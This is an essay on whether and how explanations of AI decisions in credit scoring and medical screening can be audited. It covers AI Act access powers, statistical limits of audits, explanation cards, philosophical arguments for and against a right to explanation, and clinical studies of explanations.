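Many companies rent a model over the internet from a supplier that can update or replace it without keeping the old version available. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, warns that a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn. A system's behaviour can also change while the model's weights stay the same. In an example from *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), a credit advice chatbot looks up documents before it answers, and the share of its answers with invented content rises from 4 to 9 per cent after someone rebuilds the document index.

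Incomplete records also make explanations hard to check. According to Piernot, companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the thresholds. An auditor who has only the applicant's question and the final answer can't reconstruct what the model read. Paul and Nandy propose recording the retrieved text for each request and giving every version of the document collection a digital fingerprint. This would solve the problem for new cases if the company keeps the records longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs.

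Language models add random variation, so a single rerun is weak evidence and the auditor has to compare rates over many runs. Suppose a model recommends refusal in 70 of 100 runs on the original file, which lists four enquiries, and in 40 of 100 runs when the file lists only one. That gap is far too large to be chance, so the number of enquiries affects the recommendation. The auditor still can't conclude that the applicant would have got the loan with one enquiry, because the model would have recommended refusal 40 per cent of the time. Small effects require many more runs. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 70 to 65 per cent, the auditor would need nearly 1,400 runs of each version.

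Several systems may also act in sequence. Suppose a credit agency calculates a score of 560, partly from the number of enquiries, and the bank's own model combines that score with the application. If the auditor changes the enquiries only in the bank's file, the score stays at 560 and the bank's model still rejects the application, so an explanation that correctly cites the enquiries looks false. The agency would have to recalculate the score first. In a longer chain, the bank, its software supplier, the cloud service and the developer of the underlying model may each hold part of the evidence, and the bank that owes the applicant an explanation may hold very little of it.

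The AI Act, as amended in July 2026 (text on EUR-Lex), requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Breaches can now lead to fines. The duty doesn't cover free, open-source components unless they are general-purpose AI models. It also secures access only for the provider, so a bank that only deploys a system needs its own contract.

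### What 300 successful checks prove

One audit tests one letter. To assess a bank's explanations in general, an auditor could draw 300 letters at random, take one prediction from each, such as "with one enquiry this applicant would have got the loan", and test it on the model. If a share p of all such predictions is false, the chance that all 300 hold is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If a fraction p of an explanation's predictions are false, the chance that 300 randomly chosen predictions all hold is (1 − p)^300. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.0099. If all 300 hold, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of the explanation's predictions are false. After n checks with no failures, the limit is approximately 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 successful checks. A single failure among the 300 raises the limit to about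 1.6 per cent.

Even 1 per cent can be a lot of people. If a lender sends 20,000 explanations a year, up to 200 could be false.

The limit is also an average over all the letters the auditor sampled from. Suppose applicants with a foreign credit history make up 0.5 per cent of a bank's customers, and every explanation they receive is false. The overall failure rate is then only 0.5 per cent, and 22 per cent of such audits would include none of these applicants. The auditor could draw another 300 letters from this group, but would first have to suspect a problem there.

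The calculation puts a limit on the failure rate, p, only for cases like those in the sample. Other cases can have a different rate, including next year's model, customers of a new branch, and larger changes than the ones the auditor tried. The checks must also be independent. Ten predictions from each of 30 letters provide much less evidence than one from each of 300, because one fault in a letter can affect all ten. The formula also doesn't apply if the bank chooses the letters.

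### From recorded outputs to staff interviews

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded decisions and explanations | Whether explanations contradict each other or the decisions | Whether a stated change would have changed the outcome |
| Permission to run new cases | Whether particular predictions hold | Cases that nobody tried |
| The model's weights | The same without the firm seeing the tests; for simple models, proofs about all cases | Why the model learned a pattern |
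| Training data and staff | Where a pattern came from and which explanation methods the firm considered | Whatever nobody recorded or kept |

People who can only pool the letters they have received are in the weakest position to check an explanation. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves how hard this is when explanations describe a region around a case, such as "applicants like you are refused". In the paper's setting, the auditor receives randomly drawn cases with their decisions and explanations, but can't submit new ones. The auditor needs other people who fall within an explanation's region to check whether it is accurate, so the number of cases required grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region.

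This share shrinks quickly as the number of features grows. If an explanation sets a condition on each of ten features, and a third of applicants meet each condition independently of the others, only one applicant in 59,049 meets them all. With 20 features, it is about one in 3.5 billion.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users, even with the help of a campaigning organisation, can never guarantee that a model's explanations are trustworthy. Their result is for the worst case and doesn't cover SHAP, and they accept that rules with few conditions can be auditable on tabular data. Even a successful audit of this kind would show only that the explanations match the decisions, and the explanations could still mislead in other ways. Users may have too few cases in the region an explanation covers, but an auditor who is allowed to submit invented applications can largely avoid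 this problem by creating as many test cases there as necessary.

Without that permission, auditors often train a substitute model on the recorded outputs and explain the substitute. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) repeated an audit of this kind, which the news organisation The Markup had first carried out on Amazon's product rankings. Two substitutes each predicted 69 per cent of the test data correctly, but SHAP ranked the features differently for each. Amazon could therefore blame any finding on the auditor's choice of substitute.

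Rawal and colleagues propose measuring how well each feature predicts the recorded outputs, using a formula that they train to work when random features are missing. Like the other methods, theirs identified Amazon's own brands as important, but it also identified products that Amazon sells directly. The method is useful for deciding where to investigate, but it can't test the bank's letter, because a feature such as a postcode can predict a decision without causing it. The formula also only approximates the system, so a company could still dispute it.

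An auditor who has the model's weights can run tests in private and sometimes prove that a claim holds for every case. For the network with two units, a short calculation proves that anyone with at most one enquiry and an income of €36,700 or more gets the loan. Auditors can't produce such proofs for a large language model, and the methods for studying its internal workings leave much unexplained.

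Weights also don't show why a model treats enquiries as a bad sign. An outsider might find in the training data that the bank's past customers with many enquiries defaulted more often, or that someone mislabelled a batch of records. Staff can explain who set the threshold and why they preferred one explanation method to another, which an outsider couldn't learn by rerunning the model.

### The access that the AI Act gives authorities

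Under Article 74, providers of high-risk systems must give national market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, where this is relevant and necessary for the authorities' work. The authorities can also obtain the source code on a reasoned request, but only if they need it to assess compliance and tests based on the data and documentation have not settled the matter. For a bank's credit model, the authority is normally the bank's financial supervisor.

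Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025), in *Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems in the Union Market*, criticise the law for not explaining when access is "relevant" or "necessary". They also report an objection raised during the legislative process that the data may no longer exist when an authority asks for them, and that forcing companies to keep them could conflict with data protection law.

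It is less clear whether an authority may run new cases, which would be the most useful power for testing an explanation. Rawal and colleagues read Article 74 as giving access to outputs on existing data, but not always to predictions on new data. That reading seems too narrow. General product law also lets these authorities obtain samples of a product, inspect them and reverse-engineer them, and according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 74*, they can exercise powers remotely. Inspecting a sample of software would naturally include running it. But Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou find it hard to tell what "remotely" means here, so a provider could contest an authority's right to run new cases.

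Article 74 of the Act doesn't mention weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A neural network's source code is of little use without them, because it contains only the instructions for multiplying them. Annex VII, however, expressly allows the outside bodies that certify some systems to request the trained model and its parameters.

The July amendment clarifies the powers of the European Commission's AI Office. The Office can order companies to provide access to their systems and explain them, require them to keep data, question staff during inspections and appoint independent experts. These powers cover systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both, as well as systems in very large online platforms and search engines. They would apply to a recruitment tool from the developer of the underlying language model, but not to a bank's credit scoring,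 because the amendment leaves financial institutions to their own supervisors.

If a national authority can't finish an investigation because it lacks information about a general-purpose model, it can ask the AI Office for that information. Under Article 75(3), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the AI Office must supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days.

The applicant has none of these powers but can complain to an authority. Even if the authority investigates, its duty of confidentiality may prevent it from publishing what it learns about the model.

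### Explanation cards

A lender can make an explanation easier to check by stating when it holds. A bare counterfactual makes only one prediction, and the explanation cards that Günther and colleagues propose add several more. Their card for the applicant who should save 100 Deutschmarks explains a decision tree trained on German credit data. In full, the card adds:

- The advice also holds for savings above 100 marks, provided that the applicant doesn't open a checking account.
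- Housing and other loans make no difference.
- A change of job or in the number of dependants may alter the decision.
- Applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings get the same refusal and the same advice.

An auditor can test most of these statements, for example by raising the savings to 500 marks, changing the housing, or drawing 300 young applicants who fit the last description and trying the advice on each. No test can refute the sentence about jobs, because "may alter" is compatible with any result. A lender could protect itself by describing most features that way.

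To write the card, the lender has to calculate two regions. The first contains the changed file and other files that would also get the loan. In a decision tree this is easy, because every file that passes the same yes-or-no tests ends at the same decision. The second contains refused applicants for whom the same change would work. If x₀ is the original file, x_C the changed one, f the score and t the threshold, every file x in this region must satisfy

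f(x) < t ≤ f(x + (x_C − x₀))

The left half means that the lender refuses application x as it stands, and the right half means that the lender would approve it with the advised change. The lender must also check whether going further than advised, for instance by saving more, ever hurts the application.

These guarantees are exact because the model is a single tree. A card is least useful for this kind of model, since a lender could print the path through a short tree instead. For a large neural network, a guaranteed region is much harder to calculate. A lender that only samples cases from the region gets a statistical limit like the one for the 300 letters, and the card would have to state that limit instead of promising that the advice holds.

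Günther and colleagues leave testing the cards with users to future work. They cite a 2024 study by VanNostrand and colleagues in which people found counterfactuals that cover a region easier to understand than single points. That is encouraging, but a full card contains more text and more conditions. A good test would give refused applicants either a card or a bare counterfactual and ask them to predict the decision after several changes to their file.

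### The firm's choice of explanation

A bank that refuses an applicant knows that the applicant may use its explanation to challenge the decision. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* contrasts this situation with cooperative ones, such as when a company and doctors develop a diagnostic tool together and both benefit from finding its faults. The bank benefits from making its decision look beyond dispute, yet it normally chooses the explanation method, the settings and the reference case.

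An organisation can benefit, without lying, by choosing whichever of several correct explanations draws least attention to an awkward feature. It can also deliberately make an explanation look harmless. An applicant who sees only the finished letter can't detect either practice.

The paper argues that testing is unlikely to solve this, because a test shows at best that an explanation is consistent with the model's decisions. It adds that an examiner who can run such tests would usually do better to test the decisions directly. This is right for questions about many people, such as whether a bank treats women worse than men, but less convincing for a single refusal. An auditor can't try every combination of changes to a file, and a specific explanation provides a short list of changes to try first. It also commits the bank to a claim that someone can prove false.

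The conflict of interest is smaller if someone else chooses the method before the bank sees the results. The court in Bayreuth did this when it ordered SCHUFA to report the effect of every item in the claimant's file. A supervisor could do the same for a whole industry and require firms to keep the results of every explanation method they tried, including those they didn't send. The auditor also needs to be independent, because an auditor selected and paid by the bank has a reason to choose easy tests.

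## Whether high-stakes decisions need explanations at all

Keeping old versions of a model, logging every input and paying an independent auditor all cost money. A bank or hospital could spend that money on a more accurate system instead, and some philosophers argue that people should demand accuracy rather than explanations. Others hold that people have a right to reasons however accurate the system is.

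### What people need reasons for

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes the best-known case for such a right in *The Right to Explanation*, published in 2022. One of her examples is the school system in Washington, D.C., which used a complex, proprietary model to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The teachers couldn't find anyone to tell them why they had lost their jobs. Her argument has four premises:

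1. People have a strong interest in what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. They need to be able to influence the rules, plan their lives around them, and get mistakes and unfair decisions corrected.
2. This interest weighs most where powerful institutions make decisions that people can't realistically avoid, as with credit, work and benefits.
3. Opaque decisions threaten the interest, and explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
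4. Explanations cost no more than everyone concerned, including the institutions, could reasonably accept.

The third premise needs the most defence, because evidence of a wrong may seem to be enough without an explanation. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. He had bipolar disorder, and a friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, used this to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family and wouldn't know what a red score implied. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score probably doesn't know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign. She needs to know why the employer considers her score relevant.

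Vredenburgh asks for the general rules, the grounds for them, and information about what usually causes the outcomes the rules reward, such as repaying a loan. To limit the burden, she doesn't ask for an account of how each output arose. Her example is an Australian system whose mistake is clear to anyone who knows its method. It looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second. The system would assign $1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights and demand back benefits from the 13 in which the person had no income.

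That works because the method is a simple average. For opaque models, Vredenburgh relies on simplified versions of them that computer scientists can produce with little effort or expense. But a general rule such as "more income helps" is false for the applicant with four enquiries, whose score in the small neural network falls as income rises. Vredenburgh says that false explanations are useless or harmful. So if a model follows no simple rules, her third premise supports an auditable reason for the individual case, and her fourth becomes harder to defend.

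Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, object that the explanations needed for self-advocacy can conflict with accuracy. Such explanations must be true and open to independent checks. They argue that the conflict arises wherever the decision-maker has to discover the right criteria while deciding. An experienced recruiter, for example, may recognise a good candidate without being able to state a rule that others could check. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy alone can't support a general right to detailed explanations, although legality, fairness and trust can support narrower duties. The objection is stronger for recruitment than for credit, where readable models usually predict about as well as opaque ones.

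### What institutions owe

Other arguments start from the institution's duties, so they apply even when an applicant ignores the explanation. MINT, the philosopher Seth Lazar's research lab, summarises his view as a publicity requirement that people must be able to know how others govern them and to challenge it. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe people proper consideration, and that the use of automated systems sometimes violates this duty. A loan officer who passes on a refusal without knowing whether it rests on anything relevant to the applicant has arguably not considered that applicant at all.

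Giving an explanation is only part of the duty. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes a woman who learns that a lender refused her because of a short credit history and high debts. She may understand the reasons and still have no way to challenge the decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from recourse, which means steps a person can take to get a different decision next time. Advice on recourse is based on the assumption that the decision was right. If a fraudster made three of the four credit enquiries on an applicant's record, advice to "make fewer enquiries" is useless. The applicant needs someone at the bank who is obliged to look at a police report of the fraud. But the applicant would not have thought to send that report without knowing that the enquiries decided the case.

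### Tested reliability

In 2019, Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that medicine should put accuracy before explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Patients could rely on such drugs because there was evidence that they worked.

London adds that convincing explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because a plausible theory implied this would prevent the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually refuted the theory. He therefore wants regulators to approve each system only for tasks where tests have shown it works.

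He also reads the pneumonia case differently from those who cite it in favour of readable models. The model correctly predicted that asthma patients would die less often under the care they actually received. The mistake would have been to use that prediction to decide whom to send home, because nobody had tested the model for that task. This is a fair point about the cause of the danger, but the doctors noticed the danger because they could read the model. A test would have revealed it only if someone had thought to run the right one.

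Buijsman (2026) points out in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that a reliable model also doesn't guarantee reliable decisions, because people usually decide what to do with its output. In one experiment he cites, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 55.5 per cent of the time alone and 53.9 per cent with advice from a system that was right 86 per cent of the time, because they mostly ignored its advice when they disagreed with it. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates. Those using a system that was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those using one that was 75 per cent accurate, apparently because they made less effort.

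These results refute the view that a model's accuracy alone is enough to justify using it. They don't show that explanations would help, since a hospital could instead test how doctors perform with the system, as it would test a drug in patients. Buijsman himself thinks current explanations are often inadequate, and he proposes using opaque systems only in supporting roles, where the person who decides can give reasons that don't depend on the system.

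London's argument also requires that someone find out whether the system was right, a narrower limit but one that matters more here. When a system misses a disease, the patient usually gets worse and doctors learn of the mistake. A bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and those applicants are the people most likely to demand reasons.

### Pursuing the goals directly

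In *Against Interpretability*, Maya Krishnan (2020) argues that people want to interpret models mainly as a means to other goals, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination, and that they should pursue those goals directly by whatever method works best. A process's reliability can justify relying on its results, and an auditor can detect discrimination by comparing how a system treats different groups. Tracing how a neural network reached an output may not help with either. Krishnan compares such a trace to a person answering "Why?" by describing how their neurons fired, a comparison Pedeferri (2021) repeats in a summary of the article.

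Comparing outcomes between groups detects many forms of discrimination but can miss individual cases. Suppose 1,000 Muslims and 1,000 Christians apply for loans and a bank approves 600 in each group. If religion affects the score differently at different incomes, the model may have refused 20 Muslims because of their religion and approved 20 other Muslims for the same reason, and these decisions would cancel out in the totals.

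The auditor could find the 20 by changing the religion in each file and running the model again. Krishnan could correctly reply that this requires no interpretation of the model, but it would produce an auditable reason, such as "you would have got the loan if your file had named another religion". Her advice to start from the goal is sound, and for an applicant who suspects discrimination, following it still leads to a kind of explanation.

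Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. This is hard to establish, because people who receive no reasons seldom discover that an explanation would have exposed a mistake. Rarity is also a weak argument against a right meant to protect individuals from exceptional mistakes. It counts more strongly against requiring expensive explanations for everyone, which a law could avoid by requiring detailed ones only on request.

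### The double standard

Critics of explanation requirements also object that they hold machines to a standard that no loan officer can meet. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) support some form of right to explanation but object to demands for a system's inner workings. One such demand came from a British parliamentary committee, which wanted to keep AI out of decisions with a substantial impact on people unless it could explain them fully. People usually explain their own decisions in a few sentences about the factor that seemed most important. Even judges have considerable discretion that appeal courts hardly interfere with, and research suggests that prejudicial publicity affects them much as it affects jurors.

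Zerilli and colleagues would accept a counterfactual explanation, such as one that tells a driver how little they would have had to drive at night to get the cheapest insurance rate. An auditor could test that explanation, so Zerilli and colleagues object less to auditable reasons than their paper's title suggests. The remaining dispute is whether a machine's explanation has to be true when nobody checks whether a person's explanation is.

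People may demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from machines because they wrongly believe they already understand other people. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues propose this explanation in research described by Emma Young (2022) for the British Psychological Society.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

The classic evidence on how people explain their choices comes from a 1977 article by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In an experiment it describes, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12 per cent the one on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered when the researchers suggested it.

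In another experiment, students watched an interview with a lecturer who had a foreign accent. He behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Students who saw the cold version found his accent, looks and mannerisms irritating, and many believed that these traits had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike had affected how they judged the traits.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain themselves using common theories about what influences behaviour. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by varying details in a fictional job applicant's file, such as her looks, her grades and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. For most judgements, participants' reports of what had influenced them did not match the details' actual effects, but did match the guesses of other people who had only heard which details were in the file. A recruiter's sincere explanation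 for rejecting someone may therefore be no more accurate than a stranger's guess.

Critics objected that no single shopper could have known about an effect that appears only when someone compares many choices. If position had no effect, 25 per cent of shoppers would have chosen the pair on the right, but 40 per cent did. Position may therefore have changed the choices of only 15 in every hundred shoppers, and the other 25 who chose that pair may have been right to deny that it influenced them. This weakens the evidence from the denials. But some shoppers had praised the better knit of the pair they chose, even though the stockings were identical.

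The experiments cover small choices under conditions designed to mislead, and Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people are often right about their reasons when the real cause is obvious. Still, Zerilli and colleagues are right that people's stated reasons are often unfaithful. That doesn't show that unfaithful reasons are acceptable from a machine. One could equally conclude that employers should test human decisions more, for example by sending recruiters pairs of applications that differ only in the name.

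A machine's decisions are also much easier to test. A loan officer can't forget a file and judge it again with one credit enquiry instead of four, but a bank can run a stored model on both versions in seconds. Zerilli and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people. Being able to rerun a decision is a reason to think they could be, at least where the bank has kept the model and the data.

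Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, adds that human opacity is at least familiar. People have similar brains and make known kinds of mistakes, whereas AI systems differ from each other, change quickly and may discriminate in new ways. The medicine factory's model is a more relevant example for credit than Hill's main one, an AI that turns the universe into paper clips. The factory's model rated reports as low risk because they lacked words such as "sterile". A human reviewer would hardly make that mistake, so nobody was looking for it.

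### When one model decides millions of cases

A model can also repeat the same mistake everywhere it is used. Suppose each of three banks wrongly refuses 10 per cent of creditworthy applicants, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all three refuse the same person is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. If all three use the same model and data, the chance is one in ten. Among a million creditworthy applicants, independent mistakes would leave 1,000 people unable to get a loan from any of the banks, while a shared model would leave 100,000. The claimant in Bayreuth, whom one bank after another turned away, may have been in this position.

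Zerilli and colleagues answer that some people have just as much power, since a supreme court's ruling binds a whole country. They think the required transparency should depend on what is at stake, whoever decides. This is sensible, but it supports stricter rules for a widely used credit model than for one loan officer. A supreme court also publishes its reasoning, which lawyers can challenge in later cases.

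Explanations are also more worthwhile when one system makes many decisions. An applicant who proves that a national scoring model counts closed accounts as open may correct thousands of decisions, whereas proving that a loan officer misread a file corrects only one.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Many arguments for explanations, and much of the AI Act's duty of human oversight in Article 14, depend on people being able to use explanations to recognise wrong outputs. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023. They gave 457 American clinicians written cases and chest X-rays of hospital patients with acute breathing problems, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Without AI, 73 per cent of the clinicians' diagnoses were right.

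The clinicians received predictions from a standard model for some cases and from a deliberately biased model for others. The researchers had biased it, for example, to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the image areas that had influenced the prediction.

| Advice | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
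| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the heat maps made a difference of about 2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from slight harm to a benefit of about 7 points, and even a 7-point benefit would not undo all the harm the biased model caused. Two thirds of the participants hadn't known that such models could be biased in this way, so training might improve the result.

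In 2024, Drew Prinster and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation in a study of 220 doctors who read chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. One kind marked the relevant area of the image, and the other showed similar images from earlier cases. When the advice was correct, doctors who saw the marked area were right 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 85.3 per cent for those who saw similar images. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6 and 26.1 per cent respectively, so most doctors followed bad advice with either kind of explanation. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether doctors would have done better with none.

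In 2024, Tirtha Chanda and colleagues tested 116 dermatologists on images of possible melanomas. Advice from an AI system raised their accuracy from about 66 to 72 per cent. Adding written explanations and marking the relevant areas of the image raised it to 73 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the explanations made the dermatologists noticeably more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the system.

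An experiment outside medicine suggests that explanations help when they are easy to check. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers if checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. A heat map on an X-ray rarely meets this condition, because it shows where the model responded but the doctor still has to make the diagnosis. A reason such as "Your file records four enquiries" does meet it, because the applicant can count them. The evidence therefore counts against relying on heat maps to catch a model's errors, but it is of little use for judging short factual reasons that the reader can compare with a record, because nobody in these trials was an applicant checking their own file.

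### Legal experts and a credit decision

Lawyers who advise such applicants may also find the usual methods unhelpful. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several explanations of an automated bank loan decision, including SHAP values and contrastive explanations, which present similar applications with a different result. The team collected nine valid questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews.

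The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking important information. Their views on whether the explanations satisfied the GDPR were mixed, and no method emerged as clearly compliant. Their judgement depended heavily on whether an explanation would help the customer exercise legal rights, such as contesting the decision. They also raised the conflict of interest between the bank and its customer.

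Nine chosen experts can't represent the profession, and their opinions don't show what a court would decide. The team also designed the study while the AI Act was still a draft, before the Court of Justice spelled out the right to an explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet case. The result is still a problem for providers who choose a method for its technical merits. SHAP came first in Sovrano and colleagues' ranking of methods for the AI Act, but lawyers struggled to use this kind of explanation for its legal purpose.

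### A cancer that screening missed

The hardest case for a right to explanation is a system that does better than people in a large trial but can't give auditable reasons. A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening is close to this case. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual. In the other, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

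Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI did not raise more false alarms than screening without it, and interim results had shown that it cut radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. But the percentages make the benefit look more certain than it is. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings, a difference that could be chance. Some of the additional cancers would have surfaced later, and finding them early may save lives, but others might never have caused harm. Even so, a hospital that rejected this system because nobody could explain its scores would need a very good reason.

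None of the 82 women can complain that the hospital used a worse method, because on these figures the old one was no better at finding cancers. Buijsman compares this kind of justification with the philosopher John Rawls's account of criminal trials. A trial procedure can be just if it reaches the right verdict often enough, even though it sometimes convicts an innocent person. Even so, courts give that person reasons and allow appeals.

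The woman should get a second reading of her old mammogram and an honest report of what it shows. Some cancers that appear between screenings are invisible on the earlier image, and in those cases neither the system nor the radiologist made an avoidable mistake. If the cancer was visible, she should learn what score the system gave her and how many radiologists read the image. "You scored 7, so one radiologist read your mammogram instead of two" is an auditable reason, because she or her lawyer can check it against the log and the hospital's rule. It explains how the hospital handled her case but not why she scored 7, which probably nobody today could reliably tell her.

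She is also owed an investigation into whether the system fails for women like her. An overall rate of 80.5 per cent could combine 82.1 per cent for most women with 50 per cent for a group that has one in twenty of the cancers. The hospital can look for a pattern by comparing the missed cancers, even if it can't explain any single score. The trial used one AI system in one country, so other hospitals have to check their own results. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote considers opacity in medical AI a problem to the extent that it undermines generalising results to other patients and hospitals, or the joint decisions of doctors and machines.

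European law gives a woman whose cancer was missed in AI-assisted mammography less right to an explanation than a borrower who was refused credit. Article 86 of the AI Act covers only uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, whereas a mammography system is high-risk because it is a medical device. Swedish patient insurance can compensate her without proof that anyone was to blame, if an experienced specialist would have recognised the cancer in the image. She can therefore win her claim without knowing how the system calculated her score.
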